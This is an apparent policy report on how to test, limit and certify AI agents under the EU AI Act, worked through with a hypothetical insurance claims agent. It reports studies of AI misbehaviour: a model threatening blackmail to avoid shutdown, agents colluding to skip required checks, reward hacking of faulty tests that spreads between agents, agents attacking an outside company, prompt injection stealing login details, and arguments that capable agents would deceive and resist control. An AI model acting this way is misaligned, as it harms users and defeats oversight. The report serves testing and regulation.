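An auditor who plants errors among a reviewer's cases has to know which outputs are wrong, and that depends on what the system is supposed to do. The claims agent's payment for a course of acupuncture may be right under one policy and wrong under another. The AI Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, according to the European Commission's page of definitions. If a provider reports 98% accuracy without stating the purpose, readers can't tell what the system gets right 98% of the time.

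A stated purpose is useful for testing only if the system could violate it. For example, the software company could state that the claims agent checks claims for medical costs under health policies the insurer has already issued, and pays valid claims of up to €1,000. An auditor who finds that the agent settled a claim under a travel policy, or paid €1,400 without approval, has found a violation. If the company instead described the agent as a tool for fast, fair and efficient claims handling, no record of the agent's work could clearly contradict that description.

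Some purposes are hard to state in a testable form. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so no single decision is clearly correct. A housing authority could still make the purpose testable by deciding some of the trade-offs itself, for instance by ranking families with children above single applicants who have waited longer. That is a political choice, and if the authority doesn't make it before testing starts, the testers or the agent will.

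### Purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. A use promised in a sales brochure therefore counts even if the instructions omit it.

Article 3(13) separates a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse conflicts with the intended purpose but may result from human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, that the provider could reasonably foresee.

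The difference could decide how the law treats the claims agent. The agent is probably not high-risk as long as it only handles claims. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, it would be high-risk if its purpose included evaluating a person's risk in order to offer, deny, revoke or change their cover. Suppose the agent writes a note on each claim, and the insurer's underwriters, who decide on what terms to insure people, start reading the notes to find expensive policyholders. This use is foreseeable misuse if the software company has properly excluded it. But if the company sells the notes as a help to underwriters, the use is part of the agent's purpose and the agent is high-risk, even if the underwriters use it far less than the claims department does.

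### How the Commission would read the materials

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without consistently limiting it or excluding high-risk uses, should be deemed to intend those uses as well, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. To exclude a use, the provider has to set limits that are clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials, including contracts and usage policies.

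Under this approach, the software company could make the agent high-risk by promising in a brochure to show insurers which customers will cost them money, even if its instructions restrict the agent to claims. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to draft their promotional materials with this in mind. An auditor should collect the brochures and sales presentations along with the technical file, and ask the insurer's buyers what the salesperson told them.

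The draft leaves some tension between purpose and misuse. Foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the purpose, but when a system is broadly marketed, whether a use is foreseeable also helps determine whether it is part of the purpose. The best way to reconcile the two is to count a foreseeable high-risk use as misuse if the provider has consistently excluded it, and as part of the purpose if not. Providers would then have a strong reason to write exclusions into everything they publish, which would make the purpose clearer without making the excluded uses any harder.

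According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### Systems that feed one decision

The draft would classify several systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person, so a provider could not keep a purpose narrow by dividing that work among them. A procedural or preparatory component can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable from the rest and does not feed or structure the outputs that influence the decision.

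The claims agent and the insurer's older claims software would fall outside the high-risk category even when combined, since both only handle claims. But the same approach is useful for stating their purpose. A description of the agent alone would include the queries it sends but omit the fact that the older software closes a claim when a query goes unanswered. The insurer should describe every step that leads to a payment, a refusal or a closed claim, whichever program carries it out.

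Combined systems can also fail when each part works as intended. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital with four systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before an operation. The second uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward, which are looser for low-risk patients. The fourth uses the third system's results to help allocate beds.

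The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor planned this update in advance, so it probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, and the anaesthesia and ward systems may receive inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them. The ward system could perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Schnurr asks who should be responsible for this. The draft's rule on combined systems doesn't assign responsibility, because it covers only classification. A purpose statement can at least list the inputs a system is meant to receive and the systems that depend on its outputs, so that a vendor planning an update knows whom to warn.

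### When the deployer becomes the provider

If the insurer's underwriters had the claims agent rate each policyholder's future costs and used the ratings to set premiums, they would change its purpose to a high-risk one. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the insurer would then take over the provider's duties, even though it did not write the software. These duties include carrying out a conformity assessment and registering the system.

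The software company would no longer count as the provider of that particular system, but it would have to cooperate. The Digital Omnibus spelled out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The original provider doesn't have to give this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A provider that consistently excludes high-risk uses therefore avoids both the high-risk category and the duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. The customer would have the provider's duties without the provider's documents, and might be unable to complete the assessment. This is probably a reasonable penalty for an insurer that deliberately ignores a clear limit,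 but it is harsh for an organisation that doesn't know what its staff are doing.

Staff can easily put an organisation in that position. CEE Legal Matters gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids the use of its assistant Copilot for filtering job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company would then count as having changed the system's purpose. Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers without realising it.

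Schnurr considers it clear that a company becomes a provider when it builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system, giving it a job description and a batch of CVs and getting back a ranked shortlist. It is less clear whether a company becomes one when it gives all its employees a general assistant and HR staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, but still rank the candidates by hand. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. The think tank CERRE published Schnurr's paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which sell general-purpose products, though the views are Schnurr's own. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

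Another of Schnurr's examples involves a system that is already high-risk, which a retailer buys to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, and adds attendance data and video analysis that the vendor never assessed, this is likely to be a substantial modification, which also makes the retailer a provider. If the retailer only extends the ranking to all its advertised jobs, it is less obvious whether this is a substantial modification.

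In that milder case, much depends on how the vendor worded the original purpose. Ranking applicants for a head-office job would fall outside a purpose limited to entry-level shop work, but not one that covered applicants in general. Vendors can therefore choose a broad purpose, which they have to assess across its full range, or a narrow one, which leaves customers to assess any other use. An auditor should be suspicious if a vendor states a broad purpose but has tested only a narrow part of it.

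### Operating limits for the claims agent

Even a precise purpose does not specify which methods an agent may use to achieve it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to e-mails in a simulated company and told it to pursue a broad goal, such as promoting US industrial competitiveness. When Claude learned from the e-mails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan, a method the goal did not rule out.

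Operating limits deal with this by specifying the tasks, data, tools, amounts and conditions within which an agent may act. The insurer might write these for the claims agent:

| Limit | Rule | Can software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Pay, query or propose refusing claims for medical costs under existing health policies | Yes, by checking the policy type and offering no other actions |
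| Use of results | Nobody uses the agent's notes to set premiums or to deny, cancel or change cover | Partly, by blocking underwriters' access, but staff could pass the notes on |
| Data it may open | The claimant's policy, the documents sent with the claim, and earlier claims from the past three years | Yes, through access rights for each claim |
| Data it may rely on | Medical details only if they bear on the treatment claimed | No, this needs judgement |
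| Tools | Search those records, write to the policyholder or the clinic on the invoice, and pay accounts already on file | Yes |
| Payment ceiling | €1,000 per claim, counting all invoices for the same treatment | Partly, because someone may have to judge whether two invoices belong together |
| Excluded claimants | The insurer's employees, children, and anyone with an open complaint | Yes, if the records are correct |
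| Excluded claimants | People who seem too ill to deal with letters | No, this needs judgement |
| Handing over to a person | All refusals, payments above the ceiling, and queries unanswered after 20 days | Yes |
| Handing over to a person | Contradictory documents, or doubt about whether the treatment was medically necessary | No, this needs judgement |

Software enforces a limit only if it works independently of the language model. The model may misread or disregard an instruction never to pay more than €1,000, but a payment tool that rejects any larger order without a handler's approval enforces the limit whatever the model does. For each "yes" in the table, an auditor should ask which program blocks the action and then try to make the agent break the rule.

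The limits that need judgement are harder because the agent normally makes that judgement itself. If it misses a contradiction between an invoice and a doctor's letter, it won't hand the claim over, and the payment will look ordinary. The insurer can find out how often this happens only by testing the agent on claims that experts have already judged.

Alternatively, the insurer could replace the agent's judgement about which treatments are doubtful with a cruder rule that software can enforce. It could list the treatments that most often cause disputes and send every claim for them to a person. Suppose this catches 48 of the 800 small payments a day, and only ten of those 48 are doubtful. At five minutes each, a handler would spend four hours a day on them, mostly confirming payments that were right. The rule would also miss doubtful claims for treatments that aren't on the list. It might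 still be worth having for expensive or risky treatments, where a missed case does more harm.

Every handover also needs a person with time to deal with it. About 15 claims a day close unpaid after 30 days without an answer, so the 20-day rule would send at least 15 claims a day to the claims handler. At five minutes each, these would take 75 minutes, but the handler has only one hour a day and already spends it on 80 refusals. Without more staff, the new limit would only add more nominal oversight.

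The software company and the insurer should agree on who writes each limit. The company knows what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, while the insurer knows its policyholders and its staff. The insurer can safely set limits narrower than the company's stated purpose, but wider ones could make the insurer a provider under Article 25. Someone also has to monitor the limits once the agent is in use.

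### Agents whose users set the goal

A claims agent has one job, but a general-purpose agent, such as an office assistant with access to e-mail, files and a browser, does whatever its user asks. Its provider can't list the tasks in advance, and there may be no original assessment to compare a new use with.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act is a poor fit for such agents. They read it as assuming that a system has meaningful boundaries at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each organisation has a clear role. These assumptions may hold for a credit-scoring model but can easily fail when an agent plans its own steps and adapts. They welcome the draft guidelines for clarifying when a general-purpose system is high-risk, but still see a mismatch between rules about a product and risks that appear only when the product acts in a particular setting.

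Schnurr reaches a similar conclusion about Article 25, which assumes that somebody decides to change a system's purpose. Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to clear the backlog in a shared mailbox. The assistant finds 30 job applications, rejects 22 of the applicants and offers the rest interviews. The vendor excluded recruitment in all its materials, the employer never deployed the assistant for recruitment, and the employee didn't mention it. The assistant has still selected candidates, but it is hard to identify anyone who modified its purpose.

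DLA Piper (2026) takes the opposing view that every use of a general-purpose tool has a purpose, even if the product has none in particular. It argues that the user determines the specific use, and so defines the intended purpose in the regulatory sense. A regulator could then classify each use separately instead of classifying the product. This view fits how people use such tools, but it fits the Act's wording less well, since Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider intends. It also conflicts with the draft guidelines, which treat a provider that markets a tool for everything as intending the high-risk uses too.

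An organisation can still limit a deployment without knowing every goal in advance. The employer could have kept the assistant out of mailboxes that receive applications, or let it draft replies but not send them. Either limit would have prevented the assistant from rejecting anyone by itself, whatever the employee asked for.

Gardhouse and colleagues use an Anthropic experiment to show how unpredictable agents are, but it also shows how much such limits can do. Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine, and Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The purpose was the same in both places, so stating it more carefully would probably not have helped. A till that blocked sales below cost and an approved list of products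 would have prevented the cheap cubes, the free console and the fish.

Limits of this kind work better for actions than for advice. An assistant allowed only to read and summarise can still write a misleading comparison of two candidates, and the manager who relies on it may never open their CVs. Blocking access to the applications would prevent this, but the HR department would lose much of what it wanted the assistant for. Limits also achieve little if the tools are very general. If an agent can browse freely and run its own code, a list of its tools rules out almost nothing.

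The critics are therefore right that a provider's stated purpose is a poor guide to what a general-purpose agent will do, but a deployer can still set limits that a tester can check. If the agent's tools are too broad for the deployer to write those limits, the deployer should narrow the tools before asking anyone to test the agent.

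## How much extra testing is needed, and of what kind

Once the insurer has written down the claims agent's limits, a tester can count how often the agent gets a claim wrong. The 2019 rule calls for more of this testing when people exercise less oversight. It doesn't specify how much, but a short calculation gives an amount.

### From catch rate to number of trials

Suppose that a system gets a share p of its decisions wrong, and that reviewers catch and correct a share c of those errors. The errors that still reach people, the residual errors, make up this share of all decisions:

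residual error rate = p × (1 − c)

If a system errs in 1% of decisions and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, 0.2% of decisions are still wrong after review. An organisation that wants to remove the reviewers without letting more errors through therefore needs a system that errs in at most 0.2% of decisions.

Someone then has to show that the system reaches this rate. If a system errs at rate p, its chance of getting n decisions right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence makes n large enough that a system at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

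n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

To show that the error rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 decisions without a single error. Showing that it is below 0.2% takes about 1,500. Removing reviewers who catch 80% of errors therefore multiplies the testing by five. In general, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − c), where c is the share of errors the reviewers catch.

The same formula gives the testing that a system needs under different reviewers, if an organisation will accept a residual error rate of 0.2%:

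| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Error rate the system may have | Error-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 75 |
| 80% | 1% | 300 |
| 40% | 0.33% | 900 |
| 0% | 0.2% | 1,500 |

The officer at the benefits office approves everything, so the bottom row applies. If the office assumes that the officer catches 80% of errors, it will run 300 trials instead of the 1,500 it needs.

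The figure of 1,500 trials assumes a catch rate of 80%, which is only an estimate. A reviewer who catches 80 of 100 seeded errors may have a true catch rate anywhere from about 71% to 87%, so the number of trials needed could be between about 1,000 and 2,300. A cautious tester would use the higher number, since the more errors a reviewer catches, the more trials it takes to justify replacing them.

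The choice of baseline can matter even more. At the insurer, eight of the 80 daily refusals are wrong, and the claims handler, who has 45 seconds for each refusal, misses about five of them. That leaves an error rate of 6%, and about 50 error-free test refusals would be enough to show that the agent alone can match it. If the handler had five minutes per refusal and caught 80% of the errors, the rate would be 2% and the agent would need about 150. An insurer that had neglected its reviews would therefore need less testing to justify removing them. A regulator should base the target on the harm it is willing to accept, or at least on the review that the insurer was supposed to provide.

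### Where the calculation can go wrong

The formula assumes that the test cases resemble real ones. If the tester takes 1,500 claims from a quiet month, the sample may contain few foreign invoices or rare diseases, and the result will be weak evidence of how the system handles them. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and 1,500 versions of the same dental invoice are closer to one trial than to 1,500.

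The formula also assumes that reviewers add no errors of their own. If they wrongly overturn a share f of the correct outputs, the rate becomes:

residual error rate = p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × f

With p at 1%, c at 80% and f at 1%, the total error rate is 1.19%, compared with 1% without reviewers. This happens easily when errors are rare, because the reviewers see 99 correct outputs for every wrong one. The reviewers may still be worth keeping, because wrongly sending back a refusal usually causes a delay or an unnecessary payment, while a wrong refusal may leave a patient untreated.

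Counting all errors alike can distort the result in the other direction. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, 20 of them serious, and reviewers catch all the serious errors and 60 of the 80 minor ones. That leaves 20 minor errors. A system that works without review and errs in 0.2% of decisions also leaves 20 errors, but if a fifth of them are serious, four people suffer serious harm that the reviewers would have prevented. The tester should do the calculation separately for each kind of error that matters.

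A test that permits no errors also often fails good systems. A system that errs in 0.1% of decisions, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 trials without an error. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. The tester can allow one error in about 2,400 trials, or two in about 3,150, and keep the same 95% confidence, but has to choose the number of trials and permitted errors before starting. A developer who fixes each error and reruns the same cases until all of them pass has shown only that the system can handle those cases.

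Finally, someone has to judge whether each output is correct. If an expert needs ten minutes per claim, 1,500 claims take 250 hours. Experts also make mistakes, and one who misjudges one claim in 100 cannot reliably confirm an error rate of 0.2%. Two experts could judge each claim separately and discuss their disagreements, but this would take twice as many expert hours.

These costs are a reason to test each type of action separately. If the insurer can tolerate errors in 1% of small payments but only 0.2% of refusals, refusals need five times as many trials as small payments, even though the agent makes small payments ten times as often.

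### Failures too rare to count

An insurer can collect 1,500 claims, but the same calculation calls for an impractical amount of testing when failures are rare and severe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied it to fatal car crashes. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless vehicles did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

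The failure-free test is the easiest version of the problem because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the vehicles were 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need to drive 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Less serious outcomes are much easier to test because they are more common. A failure-free test for reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles.

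Two analyses from aerospace had addressed the problem almost a quarter of a century before the report. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, regrets that the report mentions neither. Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote one of them, defends the report's conclusion in a passage that Jones (2025) quotes in another message to the list, also titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Strigini points out that the calculation assumes neither the system nor its use changes, and that its conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence.

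Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly RAND's figure, but the company says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. It has also changed its software many times over those miles, and it combines the releases in its results. Miles driven by an old release are evidence about the current one only to the extent that the two drive alike.

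Waymo has instead compared more frequent outcomes. Its vehicles were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports required by federal rules and publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. The result is strong evidence for the places and conditions in which the taxis drive. These don't include much snow, and the comparison leaves out motorways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point out that the taxis are restricted to urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

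RAND also recommended evidence other than miles driven, such as simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Reconstructions let developers test rare crashes without waiting for them to happen, but they cannot include a kind of crash that only a driverless car would cause. Before releasing new software, Waymo also writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable.

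A claims agent can have rare failures too. To rule out a rate above one death per million refusals, the tester would need three million error-free refusals, which would take the insurer more than a century to produce at 80 a day. For such failures, the insurer has to rely on limits that make them impossible or on tests that deliberately provoke them.

### Repeated runs and long tasks

An agent based on a language model can handle the same task differently each time, so one success is weak evidence that it will succeed again. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, it has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸ = 0.43). An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth also averages 90%, but it would succeed eight times in a row on 90% of its tasks. Testers can tell the two agents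 apart only by running each task several times. The difference matters because the insurer could send the claims that an agent consistently gets wrong to a person, but it could not predict which claims an erratic agent would get wrong. Erratic decisions are also unfair, since two policyholders with identical claims may get different answers.

Repeating a test is just as useful for finding dangerous behaviour. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber security test in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. One run chosen at random would have had a 92% chance of showing no such action.

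Long tasks give errors more chances to accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 61% of the time. Some failures may not occur in short tests. Gardhouse and Oueslati mention goals that shift gradually and breakdowns that emerge only after extended interaction with the real world. They consider the AI Act's approach to robustness too narrow to deal with these.

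*Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes an experiment in which Shi, Zhang and Yang had pairs of agents complete ten tasks in succession and check each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log, and the pair earned points for each correct verdict. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters and the agents could send each other at most 1,000 per turn, so following the rule meant rejecting everything and earning nothing. Across ten leading models, the agents colluded to ignore the rule in 94% of the ten-task sequences and in 66% of individual rounds.

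The researchers built the conflict into the task, so 94% is not an estimate of how often agents collude at work, though real organisations do sometimes set rules that staff cannot follow and still meet their targets. The agents solved 85% to 94% of the underlying tasks correctly, so most of the approvals they gave without checking were probably right. A tester who scored only the final answers would have missed almost all of the rule-breaking. At the insurer, a long test could take simulated claims through several months of queries, replies and reminders, and score whether the agent followed its limits as well as whether it paid the right amount.

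### Hostile inputs and injected faults

The formula n = 3/p doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. If one invoice in 10,000 would trick the claims agent, a test of 1,500 ordinary invoices probably won't include one, but a fraudster who discovers such an invoice can send it every day.

The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an attacker who planted instructions in a web page. An agent that visited the page for its user followed them and sent the user's login details to an outside server. They add that the AI Act lists older attacks, such as corrupting training data, but not prompt injection. A tester who worked only from the Act's list could therefore pass an agent that follows instructions planted in web pages.

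A tester at the insurer could hide a line in an invoice telling the agent that a senior handler has already approved the claim. This test is more useful if it measures both how often the agent obeys and what happens when it does. If the trick works on 2% of invoices, a fraudster who sends 100 has an 87% chance of at least one success. But a payment tool that rejects anything above €1,000 without real approval would limit the loss on each claim to €1,000, even if the trick worked. Because attackers invent new tricks, good results on these tests go out of date faster than good results on ordinary claims.

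Faults can do similar damage without an attacker. To inject a fault, the tester breaks something the agent depends on to see how the agent responds. The policy database might return another customer's record, or the bank might carry out a payment but fail to confirm it. If the agent then orders the payment again, it pays twice.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether coding agents would cheat when given a faulty test. Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which deliberately expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code to satisfy particular tests, and told the agent to write ABORT and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the problem. Among agents working alone,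 all running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated by making the faulty test pass. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

### Stopping, handing over and releasing in stages

Vaid's experiment also tests whether agents hand problems over to people, because an agent can use the ABORT option to report a fault. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 runs in which it could see that a teammate's cheat had succeeded. Most of the other models Vaid tested often cheated in the same situation. A tester who gave the agents only solvable problems would not have discovered this difference. At the insurer, an equivalent test would mix ordinary claims with some that the agent should not decide, such as those with contradictory documents. The tester should count both the claims the agent wrongly keeps and those it needlessly hands over, since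 the handlers have little time to spare.

A test of the stop button should cover what happens after the agent stops. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the AI Act treats the stop button as straightforward, although an agent may have taken actions that nobody can undo and may have no safe state to return to. If the head of claims halts the claims agent, policyholders' replies to its queries go unread, but the insurer's older software continues to count the days. After 30 days, that software could close the claims of people who answered on time. A test that only checked whether the agent stopped would miss this, so the tester should leave the agent off for a simulated month and see what the other systems do.

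The test should also include the people involved. If the agent pays claims at an even rate around the clock, it makes about 33 small payments an hour. The on-call engineer who can switch it off at night knows nothing about claims and might need several hours to recognise a fault. The tester could simulate a fault at 3 a.m. and count the payments the agent makes before anyone stops it.

Real use will differ from even good tests, which is why systems are released in stages. The insurer could first have the agent propose decisions while staff still make them, and compare the two. It could then let the agent handle 5% of small payments, or 40 a day, and give it the rest only if the results met a standard set in advance. At that rate, the agent would take 38 days to handle 1,500 payments. Finding wrong refusals would take longer, because some policyholders take months to appeal and others never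 do.

An early stage of release may establish little about serious harm. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo's taxis had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had about a 15% chance of having none. Crashes with any reported injury are more informative, because Waymo had about seven where human drivers would have had about 55. An organisation that releases a system in stages should therefore look for minor failures that tend to accompany serious ones, rather than wait for the serious ones.

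### Groups of agents

All of these tests can examine one agent at a time, but organisations increasingly run many agents together. The insurer might run hundreds of copies of the claims agent and let them share notes on handling particular clinics. Most of Vaid's 17 experiments, which involved 20,111 agents, examine what happens when agents can see one another's work.

Vaid gave each agent a shared record of the code that its teammates had submitted. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and as rejected if it did not. Correct code therefore got the label "rejected". In most experiments Vaid planted a cheat in the record and changed one detail at a time, which makes it possible to say what caused the difference. These results come from several of the experiments, all with gpt-5.6-luna:

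| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

Some teams cheated without any example to copy. In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the agents' instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

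Rejecting a cheat did not undo its influence, probably because the record still showed how to do it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed the cheat as accepted.

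Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

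The results also differed by model. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. The increase was smaller for gpt-5.6-terra, where 17% cheated without the example and 58% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so these results do not establish a general ranking. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and it is uncertain how often a first cheat would appear in ordinary work.

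*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study with more mixed results, in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems and stored accepted proofs in a shared library. One agent found a way to redefine mathematical symbols so that a hard problem became trivial, and the automatic checker accepted the result. Nobody had planted this cheat, and other agents learned it from the library and from private messages. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the method spread in 27 minutes and that 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter raised the alarm. The agents that complained could not stop the others, which suggests that an organisation should send such complaints to a person or program that can.

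It is less clear how strongly misbehaviour spreads outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents at OpenAI that shared exploits on a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged misbehaviour more than caused it.

Agents that copy one another are not independent trials, so a tester who runs 256 connected agents and sees no cheating has tested only one group. Even if 12 groups showed no problem, 22% of such groups could still go wrong. The insurer should test copies of the claims agent together, with the shared notes they will have in use, and repeat the test with many separate groups. It could also plant a bad example, such as a note that an €1,800 invoice went through as two payments of €900, and count how many copies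 follow it. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the claims agent, that would mean checking a payment against the limits before any other copy could learn from it.

### Agents that may be too dangerous to test

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that no amount of testing would be enough for agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a reward. The researchers argue that if people can withhold that reward, a sufficiently capable agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the process when it gets the opportunity. More generally, they argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, because human interference can prevent an agent from reaching its goal.

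They consider testing unlikely to reveal this. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the research centre where Cohen worked, argues that a tester can find out whether an agent would escape control only by giving it an opportunity, which a capable agent might take. Without an opportunity, an agent that is waiting for one will behave just like a safe agent. A fake opportunity avoids the danger only if the agent cannot tell it is fake. Models increasingly recognise tests, and OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, describes more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

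Events in 2026 support the part of the argument about danger. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests, some of which were impossible to pass honestly. While looking for ways to exploit the scoring system, the agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Investigators assembled by the research nonprofit METR had too much data to read themselves, so they relied on one of the models that had taken part. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

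The same incident counts against the claim that testing won't uncover dangerous tendencies, since the agents showed theirs during a test. Vaid's faulty test and the AI Security Institute's runs also exposed behaviour that developers would want to prevent. Defenders of the argument can answer that it concerns more capable agents, which would have hidden their intentions. Results from today's agents can't settle whether that is true, so the argument is difficult to refute or to use as a basis for law.

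Testers can also reduce the danger by containing the agent. In the AI Security Institute's test, for example, cutting off internet access would have blocked the actions against outsiders. But this makes the test less realistic, because an agent may behave differently without internet access. Containment eases the dilemma for moderately capable agents, but helps less with an agent that can find flaws in the container.

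A ban would also have to specify which agents it covers. Regulators might use training compute as a proxy for capability, but *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) argues that this is insufficient and that agents should be regulated by how far they operate on their own. That would be easier to observe in use, but a ban on building agents has to apply before anyone can observe them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an alternative to such agents, a "Scientist AI" that would be highly effective without having goals of its own. If it worked, society would lose less by forbidding the agents. But a company could still connect it to tools and have it choose actions, so someone would have to prevent that too.

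The argument does not apply to the claims agent, whose tools let it read records, send messages and make limited payments. Its worst failures are serious for patients, but a test with invented claims and a disconnected bank account can contain them. The case for refusing permission is strongest when a failure would be irreversible and no test environment could reliably contain it. Running more trials cannot then make up for the missing safeguards, because a single failed trial could cause the harm that the testing was meant to prevent.

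## What a certificate covers, and who issues it

A certificate for the claims agent lets policyholders and regulators rely on an outside body, rather than having to trust test results the insurer publishes itself. No law requires a certificate for an agent like this, so the procedure below follows general practice under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products.

### Certifying the claims agent

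Neither company could get a useful certificate alone. The software company controls the agent's language model, instructions and tools. The insurer sets the payment ceiling, runs the older claims software and decides how much time its handlers have. Suppose they apply together.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The applicants propose it and the certification body accepts or changes it | They fix the software version, tools, operating limits, types of policy and review arrangements |
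| Evidence | Both applicants | The software company supplies its documentation and earlier tests, and the insurer supplies review times, override rates and appeals |
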